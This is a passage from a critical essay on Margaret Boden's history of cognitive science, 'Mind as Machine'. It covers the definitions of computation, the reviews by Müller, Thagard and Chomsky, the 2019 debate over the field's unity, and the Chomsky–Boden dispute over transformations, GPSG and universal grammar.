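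Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved such puzzles, and compared the order of their remarks with the order in which the rules applied. A program that tried every combination of digits would also find the answer but would not explain how people do it. However, people do not voice everything they think, and a theorist can always add a rule to fit an awkward remark. Later psychologists reduced the risk of adding such rules by using one fixed set of mechanisms for many tasks. Boden discusses two such systems, SOAR (p. 430) and John Anderson's ACT (p. 435).

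The vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any such system (p. 419). One can explain a cash register by saying what it computes and why (it computes sums, because the bill is the total of the prices), what steps it follows (adding column by column and carrying), or what it is made of. Production systems are theories about the steps a system follows.

Boden's admission about the mind's architecture, which Harman quotes, comes from this chapter. Psychologists had good computational theories of separate abilities, such as solving puzzles or seeing edges, but no theory of how those abilities fit together.

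### What counts as computation

Boden concedes that Turing computation, the step-by-step manipulation of symbols, "doesn't cover cybernetics, nor even connectionist AI", so she proposes a "wider notion" (p. 13). Rules for manipulating symbols do not explain what a neural network is doing, even when it runs on an ordinary computer.

Boden returns to the problem near the end of chapter 16, in "Computation as a Moving Target" (p. 1414). Müller quotes two wider definitions from these pages. One defines computation as "whatever methods are actually used in computer modeling" (p. 1416). The other ties it to meaning, so that a system computes only if its states are about something (p. 1418). Boden admits that this second definition is the least clear of the three senses. She defends widening the term by arguing that limiting it to Turing's sense would be "as unreasonable as restricting 'physics'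 to the mathematics available to Galileo" (p. 1418).

Müller thought none of this would work. He considered the definition by modelling methods circular and Turing's notion of computation the only precise one. He argued that if "the mind is a computer" refers to a digital computer, many cognitive scientists reject the claim, and he thought it was false too. If computing means any information processing, everything is a computer and the claim is trivial. In his view, that leaves only the idea of a machine, which cell biologists and economists also use.

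The comparison with Galileo is Boden's best reply, and it is partly right. A science can replace its first mathematics, and Müller was wrong to say that only digital computation is precise, since Shannon had given an exact account of analogue computing machines in 1941. But physicists could replace Galileo's mathematics because they still had falling bodies and planets to explain. Boden needs computation to define her subject, so she cannot leave its meaning to future modellers. Her definition by modelling methods is also too broad, because it would count hurricanes as computing just because meteorologists model them on computers.

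The definition by meaning is more promising. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends a version in which laptops and nervous systems compute because their states have meanings, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not. This avoids triviality and covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, but it leaves out much of Boden's material. The chemicals in Turing's embryo do not stand for anything. The tortoise is a doubtful case, since lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use it as an example of a simple link from stimulus to action, in contrast to an animal that builds and consults an internal model of the world. So the definition suits the researchers who chose meaning in Boden's schism but excludes many who chose adaptation.

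Müller is therefore right about definition, because no single sense of computation covers all of Boden's chapters and is still interesting. He is less convincing about the history. The people in these chapters shared a method. They explained an ability by its abstract organisation, whatever the material, and then built something organised in that way to see what it did. Boden credits cybernetics with teaching scientists to think in this way rather than about matter and energy. The fields also shared ideas and members. Turing worked on computers, intelligence and embryos. Grey Walter built a circuit that learned to associate two stimuli, and he noticed that it could respond to part of an association as if the whole were present, an ability that connectionists celebrated thirty years later. Economists build models too, as Müller says, but a historian can tell a connected story without a definition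 that excludes economists. Müller himself granted that the book deepens one's understanding of the "family resemblance" among its subjects.

### Thagard and Feldman

In *Theory and experiment in cognitive science*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2007) called the book "masterfully broad" but thought it gave a somewhat misleading picture of the field because it relatively neglected research in psychology and neuroscience. He said that cognitive science ideally combines theory with experiment.

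Chapters 7 and 14 devote 286 pages to those two subjects, about a fifth of the text, but Boden organises both chapters around theories and models and brings in experiments mainly where they bear on one. She gives ten pages to feature-detectors (pp. 1130–1140), the nerve cells that experimenters found to respond to one kind of thing, such as a small dark object moving across a frog's view. The subsection on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers scan people's brains during mental tasks, has about four pages (pp. 1220–1224), though it was one of the busiest areas of research when she wrote. Thagard's complaint is therefore fair about brain scanning but too strong about the physiology of single cells. He nevertheless recommends the book as a comprehensive history in *Cognitive Science*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

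The computer scientist Jerome Feldman, an early connectionist, also reviewed the book. In *Odd man out*, Boden (2008) replied to both men and said that they had engaged with it seriously, but that her third reviewer, Chomsky, had not.

### Whether the field held together

Müller predicted in his review that the disciplines would drift apart into loose cooperation. He said cognitive science conferences already consisted of cognitive psychology "with a decoration of some other disciplines". Eleven years later, in *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested the field's unity with four measures: authors' affiliations in the journal *Cognitive Science*; the journals linked to it by citation in 2000, 2007 and 2014; the subjects in which members of cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates; and undergraduate courses in North America. They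 found that psychology had largely absorbed the field's research and that universities did not agree on what to teach, and they concluded that cognitive science had never become a coherent interdisciplinary field.

Most of the replies accepted the findings but rejected the conclusion. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2019), argues that the founders never wanted a single theory. When Gentner asked two of them, Don Norman said he "most definitely did NOT" expect one coherent view of cognition, and Allan Collins said he had not thought about the question. Both were looking back forty years, prompted by a critical article, but their answers fit the founders' behaviour. When connectionists challenged symbolic theories in the 1980s, the journal's editors published the connectionists' papers.

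Gentner agreed that psychology had become too dominant. Psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in the journal issues she sampled from 1978, and more than half in the 2008 issues. She also reported R. P. Cooper's figures on the fields that authors listed when they submitted papers, often more than one per paper. Between 2002–2006 and 2015–2019, psychology fell from 78.0 to 70.7 per cent and AI and computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent, while linguistics rose from 21.3 to 25.2 per cent.

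These numbers support Boden's view that psychology is at the centre of the field's subject matter, but they fit less well with her view that AI supplies the field's theories. Gentner's explanation is that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require them to think about the nature of cognition. A single journal is an imperfect guide, since psychologists can borrow ideas from AI without AI researchers submitting papers to it. Still, by this measure, the two fields interact much less than they did when Boden wrote.

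Other defenders disputed the standard of success. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, said that the critics had misunderstood the nature of the field and that it was thriving in research and teaching. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* (2019) argues more modestly that cognitive science is alive and well but has not followed the path its founders expected. All these people work in the field and have an interest in its survival. In 2023, philosophers and psychologists were still debating whether to speak of cognitive science or the cognitive sciences.

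In the most constructive reply, *Becoming cognitive science* (2019), the psychologist Robert Goldstone proposed that the field studies agents that have goals, including their own persistence, and use knowledge to pursue them. This definition would bring together the two sides of Boden's schism, since Ashby studied persistence and Newell and Simon studied the use of knowledge. It would exclude Turing's embryo, but Grey Walter's tortoises nearly qualify. When their batteries ran low, bright light no longer repelled them, and they could steer into a lighted hutch to recharge.

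## The dispute over Chomsky and linguistics

Linguistics was one of the founding disciplines of cognitive science, and Boden's chapter on it is the most disputed in the book. She credits Noam Chomsky with making syntax impossible for anyone in the field to ignore by the early 1960s (p. 590). She also argues that he owed more to others than his admirers realise, that a rival theory defeated his, and that linguistics then lost its central place. Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, replied that she had cast him as "the demon who almost destroyed the field" and had got nearly everything wrong.

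### Rules, transformations and universal grammar

A generative grammar is an explicit system of rules that specifies the sentences of a language and their structure. Take the English sentence "I wonder which book Mary bought". One rule forms a clause from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another forms a verb phrase from a verb and a noun phrase. These rules produce "Mary bought which book" when the noun phrases are "Mary" and "which book" and the verb is "bought". Linguists call these phrase-structure rules because they group words into phrases as well as ordering them.

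English speakers put "which book" first, so Chomsky used another type of rule, the transformation, which turns one structure into another. Here it moves the question phrase to the front of its clause. That explains why "bought", which normally needs an object, has nothing after it, and why listeners still understand "which book" as the thing Mary bought. Phrase-structure rules could list clauses with missing objects separately, but Chomsky argued that this would be clumsy and leave the connection unexplained.

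Since he thought that children could not learn such rules just from the speech they hear, he proposed that they are born with a basis for language, which he called universal grammar. In his version from around 1980, known as principles and parameters, the principles hold in every language, while each parameter has a few possible settings and the child has to discover which one their language uses. One principle is that rules apply to phrases, so a child would never guess that English moves the third word of a clause. One parameter is whether question phrases move at all. In Mandarin they stay where they are. The Cambridge linguist Ian Roberts gives an example in *The Mystery of the Overlooked Discipline* that translates word for word as "Zhangsan wonders Lisi bought what".

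### Boden's case

Boden begins with a "health warning" about "the passions that swirl under any discussion of Chomsky" (p. 591). Casper thought this was a bizarre way to introduce him. Roberts, who works in Chomsky's tradition, thought it was arguably sensible, given how personal the attacks on Chomsky have been.

She then lists ten beliefs, the "tenfold Chomsky myth", that she attributes to people who treat him as a guru (p. 592). They believe that his work was always mathematically rigorous, that his theory is correct in its essentials, that his arguments for inborn knowledge of language were convincing when he made them, and that later evidence has put such knowledge beyond doubt. The other six beliefs are historical: that his work in the 1950s was wholly original; that his writings of the 1960s completed a great rationalist tradition; that nobody could have modelled language on computers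 without his grammar; that he brought down behaviourism; that he revived linguistics; and that linguistics is still as prominent in cognitive science as it was from the late 1950s to the 1970s. Chomsky and Roberts both complain that she names nobody who holds these beliefs. But the list is a fair guide to her chapter, since she spends much of the chapter arguing against one or another of the beliefs.

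Boden's argument about originality is sound where it concerns Zellig Harris, Chomsky's teacher (p. 624). Harris used transformations before Chomsky did, though he used them to connect one sentence with another, such as an active sentence with its passive. Chomsky applied them to abstract structures that might look unlike any actual sentence. Chomsky says in his reply that generative grammar was completely foreign to the linguists of Harris's school, which is true of the overall project but too strong about transformations.

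Boden accepts the main argument of Chomsky's 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, in which the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by stimulus, response and reward. These terms are clear enough when a rat presses a lever for food, but not when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that some property of the painting controlled the response, but if the person had said "tilted", Skinner would have named a different property. He can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so his theory can't predict what anyone will say.

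Boden disputes Chomsky's place in the revolt against behaviourism. She calls him "an enthusiastic latecomer" and says cognitive scientists overlooked an earlier rebel, the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley, until the 1960s. Chomsky points out that he had discussed Lashley in the 1959 review. He is right, but this supports her larger point that the revolt began without him. Her section on his "Political agenda" (p. 639) is weaker. According to Chomsky, her evidence is an article he wrote years after the review, about a later book in which Skinner had an openly political programme.

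### The replies of 2007 and 2008

Chomsky is sarcastic throughout his reply, but he makes the serious complaint that when Boden needs evidence against him, she quotes somebody who agrees with her. She admitted that she lacked the mathematics to read *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory*, his long 1955 manuscript, and relied on colleagues who called its mathematical arguments "maladroit" and "plain wrong". Chomsky says that the manuscript has no mathematical arguments, only descriptions of language in a formal notation.

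Roberts found a similar imbalance in Boden's account of later work. Minimalism, Chomsky's research programme since about 1991, gets five lines and then a paragraph made up mostly of quotations from a very hostile review. Rival theories get several pages each. Boden said that she had "no axe to grind" (p. 594), but a colleague at Sussex invented the rival theory she liked best.

However, Roberts thought Boden's pages on Chomsky's work from 1957 to 1965 were clear and largely accurate. Since Roberts is a linguist on Chomsky's side, this is good evidence against Chomsky's claim that virtually every reference to him is fanciful. It also makes Chomsky's belief that Boden had hardly looked at anything he wrote hard to accept.

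Boden reports that Chomsky's followers keep dissenters out of departments and journals. Chomsky answers that one of the supposed outcasts was a full professor in his department at MIT, which also offered a permanent post to a prominent supporter of the rival theory. Roberts adds that every critic Boden quotes had a successful career at a major institution. He failed to place his own defence of Chomsky with three journals before a Romanian one published it in 2014, which hardly suggests that Chomsky's followers control the journals.

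Boden answered Chomsky's review in *Odd man out* in 2008. Her university's public record of the article has only the abstract, in which she calls the review "sadly unscholarly" and defamatory, and says it will mislead readers about her book's tone and content. She was right about the tone, since a reader of his review would not guess that she had written "for the field as a whole, he was a Good Thing". He also quotes her without page numbers, which makes his charges tedious to check. The abstract does not answer his technical objections.

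### Can a transformational grammar generate anything?

Boden writes that transformational grammars "have the same power as a Turing machine". According to Chomsky, she concludes that his theory is empty because it would allow any language. Her claim goes back to a 1973 theorem by Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie, who proved that grammars of the type Chomsky described in 1965 can generate any set of strings that a Turing machine can list.

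One way to prove this uses padding. Suppose a Turing machine accepts a string after a very long calculation. A powerful kind of phrase-structure rule can check the calculation if it has room, so rules of this kind generate the string followed by enough dummy symbols to provide that room. A transformation then deletes the dummy symbols. Since it can delete any number of them, the calculation can be as long as necessary.

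Chomsky's objection depends on the difference between weak and strong generation. A grammar weakly generates strings of words and strongly generates their structures. For example, "old men and women" is one string with two structures, since "old" may apply to the men alone or to both the men and the women. Two grammars can produce the same strings but assign them different structures.

Chomsky gives the example of a language whose sentences are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. Two phrase-structure rules can generate these strings: a sentence can be *a*, or *a* followed by another sentence. But the rules give *aaa* the nested structure [*a* [*a* [*a*]]], whereas a plain row of three letters has no nesting. In the strong sense, then, a transformational grammar cannot generate even this simple language, and he calls the claim that it can generate every language "plainly false".

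Boden is right about the theorem, and Chomsky can call it false only by giving "generate" a sense that Peters and Ritchie did not use. But he is right that his theory was not empty. It included a procedure for choosing between grammars that fit the same data, so it could favour some languages over others even if it excluded none. The theorem still exposed a weakness, because a theory of human language should exclude most of what a Turing machine can produce. Later versions of the theory exclude far more. With thirty parameters of two settings each, for example, the number of possible grammars would be finite, at about a billion.

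### Did Gazdar defeat transformations?

The rival theory was generalized phrase structure grammar (GPSG), which Gerald Gazdar developed at Sussex around 1980. Instead of using transformations, he labeled phrases with what they were missing. In his notation, S/NP means a clause (S) that lacks a noun phrase (NP), and VP/NP means a verb phrase that lacks one. Simplified rules for "which book Mary bought" look like this.

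| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Question → NP S/NP | The question is a noun phrase ("which book") and a clause that lacks one |
| S/NP → NP VP/NP | The clause has its subject ("Mary"), so the gap is in the verb phrase |
| VP/NP → V NP/NP | The verb phrase has its verb ("bought"), so the gap is the object |
| NP/NP → nothing | Speakers leave the gap silent |

Boden describes this work under the heading "Transformations trounced" (p. 660). She was impressed that a GPSG can be converted into a context-free grammar, in which each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of its neighbours. For any given context-free grammar, a computer can analyse a sentence in time that grows at most with the cube of the sentence's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by at most about eight. She considered this "computational tractability" so important that she made it a section heading (p. 665).

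Chomsky replies that researchers had known for twenty years that GPSG was intractable, and cites a 1987 book by Edward Barton, Robert Berwick and Eric Ristad. They counted both the grammar and the sentence as part of the problem. GPSG is a very compact notation, and converting it can produce an enormous number of ordinary rules. Twenty yes-or-no features can define more than a million categories. The time needed to analyse a sentence can therefore grow exponentially or worse with the size of the grammar.

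Both results are correct. Boden's measure suits an adult, who uses the same grammar for decades, but it leaves out the extra computation that a huge grammar requires. The other measure suits a child who has to consider many grammars. In any case, Chomsky does not regard intractability as a serious objection to a theory, and Roberts thinks intractability may simply be a fact about human languages.

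According to Chomsky, Boden also reports Gazdar's conclusion that GPSG "could describe the whole of English" and seemed to fit about twenty other languages. Chomsky says that nobody familiar with human languages could claim so much for any theory. Stuart Shieber had found a clear counterexample in 1985. In Swiss German, a clause meaning "we let the children help Hans paint the house" can have the order "we the children Hans the house let help paint". The three noun phrases after "we" go with the three verbs in the same order. The grammar has to match each noun phrase to its verb, because "help" requires a different case ending from "let" and "paint". A context-free grammar can handle nested pairs, in which the last noun goes with the first verb, but not crossed pairs in clauses of unlimited length. GPSGs are context-free, so none can fit Swiss German.

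Shieber's argument is awkward for Chomsky too, because it concerns strings, and Chomsky doubts that results about weak generation (which strings a grammar can produce) have any significance for human language. But a grammar that cannot produce the right strings cannot give them the right structures either.

Gazdar showed that linguists could describe a great deal of English without transformations. That is a good reason not to take transformations for granted, but "trounced" is too strong a word for it. Chomsky remarks that by this standard he had trounced them himself in his undergraduate thesis of 1949, which didn't use them either. He now thinks that transformations require no extra rules. His later theory has one basic operation, Merge, which joins two items into a larger one. For example, Merge joins "bought" to "which book" and then adds "Mary". If it joins "which book" to the result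 a second time, and the speaker pronounces only the first copy, the phrase has moved without any special rule. The choice between the two approaches is largely a matter of taste. Linguists who care most about simple basic operations will find Merge attractive, while those who want a grammar they can run on a computer may still prefer Gazdar's approach.

### What is universal grammar?

Boden writes that it is unclear what universal grammar will turn out to be, "if it exists at all". Chomsky thinks this doubt makes no sense, because "universal grammar" is the name for the theory of whatever is genetic in the human capacity for language. He points out that his granddaughter learned a language, while her kitten, with the same experience, did not, and argues that either her genes made a difference or it was a miracle. Boden mentions that children might learn language with a combination of abilities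 that evolved for more general purposes. Chomsky says that in that case the combination is universal grammar.

By Chomsky's definition of universal grammar, Boden was wrong to doubt that it exists. But the definition is so broad that even his opponents believe in universal grammar. Boden herself cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, a leading behaviourist, as accepting whatever innate structure language learning requires. The controversial claim is that some of this structure is specific to language, and Boden's doubt is reasonable if it is about that claim. The fact that kittens cannot learn language does not help to settle the question, since they cannot learn algebra either.

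The theory of principles and parameters would have provided better evidence. Boden gives it two paragraphs (pp. 650–651), which Roberts calls accurate, but she offers no examples. Harman complained, incorrectly, that she does not discuss the theory. His complaint still deserves attention because he had objected to Chomsky's views on innate knowledge in the 1960s. He says that Chomsky's reasons became clearer over time, and that the theory explains otherwise obscure patterns in how languages differ.

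Roberts describes one such pattern. English speakers put a verb before its object and a preposition before its noun, as in "to London". Japanese speakers put the verb after its object and say the equivalent of "Japan from". Roberts cites the linguist Matthew Dryer's figures for 981 languages.

| | Prepositions | Postpositions (after the noun) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 454 | 41 |
| Object before verb | 14 | 472 |

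About 94 per cent of the languages are consistent. A single parameter, which puts the main word of a phrase either first or last, would explain this, and a child who had learned one order could infer the other. But linguists outside Chomsky's tradition discovered the pattern, and it has other possible explanations. For example, prepositions often develop from verbs and may keep the verbs' position. Related languages also inherit their word order from a common ancestor, so these are not 981 independent cases. Boden should have given the theory more space, but she did not have to treat it as established.

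Roberts also quotes a 2002 paper in which Chomsky and two colleagues say that no known general learning mechanism can acquire a natural language from evidence alone. Large language models have since done so, with no rules of grammar built in. But they train on far more language than any child hears, so their success does not settle what a child needs to learn one.

### The "invented" quotation

Boden also accuses Chomsky's followers of neglecting languages other than English. Chomsky has a good answer. His first grammar was of Hebrew, his early colleagues and students worked on Russian, Turkish and the Native American language Hidatsa, and after Kenneth Hale arrived in 1967, MIT became a centre for the study of Australian and American languages.

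Chomsky's objection to one of Boden's quotations is weaker. Following a Finnish critic, she quotes him as saying that he has "not hesitated to propose a general principle" about all languages after studying just one. Chomsky calls the quotation "presumably invented", but it is genuine, apart from a small slip in the wording. It comes from his opening paper in *Language and Learning* (1980), the record of his debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget. He argued there that children are not specially adapted to learn English rather than Japanese, so any inborn principle they need to learn one language must be common to all humans.

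In his reply to Boden, Chomsky also calls the statement a truism. He says linguists can conclude from one language that universal grammar permits question words to stay in place. This is true, but it shows only what languages may do. Evidence from one language can support a general principle about what all languages must do only if children could not have learned the principle from what they hear. Many linguists deny that this condition is met.

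### Was linguistics eclipsed?

Boden ends her account of Chomsky with "Linguistics eclipsed" (p. 666). She blames his 1965 distinction between competence (what speakers know about their language) and performance (what they do with it), which in her view put a "firewall" between linguistics and psychology. Chomsky replies that everybody needs the distinction, and Roberts observes that he is still a native speaker of English when he is asleep. They are right that the distinction is needed. Chomsky also points to the many studies of how children acquire grammar, which connect the two disciplines.

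George Miller and other psychologists lost interest when they realised that transformations describe the structure of sentences and not operations in the mind, according to a better explanation that Harman reports from the same chapter. They had hoped that sentences with more transformations would take longer to understand. On the theory of the time, "The book was stolen" needed one more transformation than "The book was stolen by someone", to delete the last two words, yet people did not find the shorter sentence harder. Roberts says that these psychologists had the wrong theory of transformations, and were wrong to assume that the steps of a grammar happen one after another in the listener's head. Roberts may be right, but the psychologists would still have had no obvious way to test the theory, which is reason enough to turn to something else.

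Roberts concedes that the eclipse is real, and that most cognitive scientists feel free to ignore current work on syntax. Jackendoff (2017), in *In Defense of Theory*, agrees that formal theories of mental representation have lost the importance they had in the field's early days. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues (2015), including Chomsky, write that linguistics is "firmly positioned within the cognitive sciences", but this is a claim about where it belongs and doesn't show how many psychologists read it. Boden's heading is still too broad. In Gentner's figures, authors submitting papers to the field's main journal listed linguistics more often in the late 2010s than just before Boden's book came out. Those papers cover every kind of linguistics, while the other disciplines had stopped following Chomsky's kind in particular.
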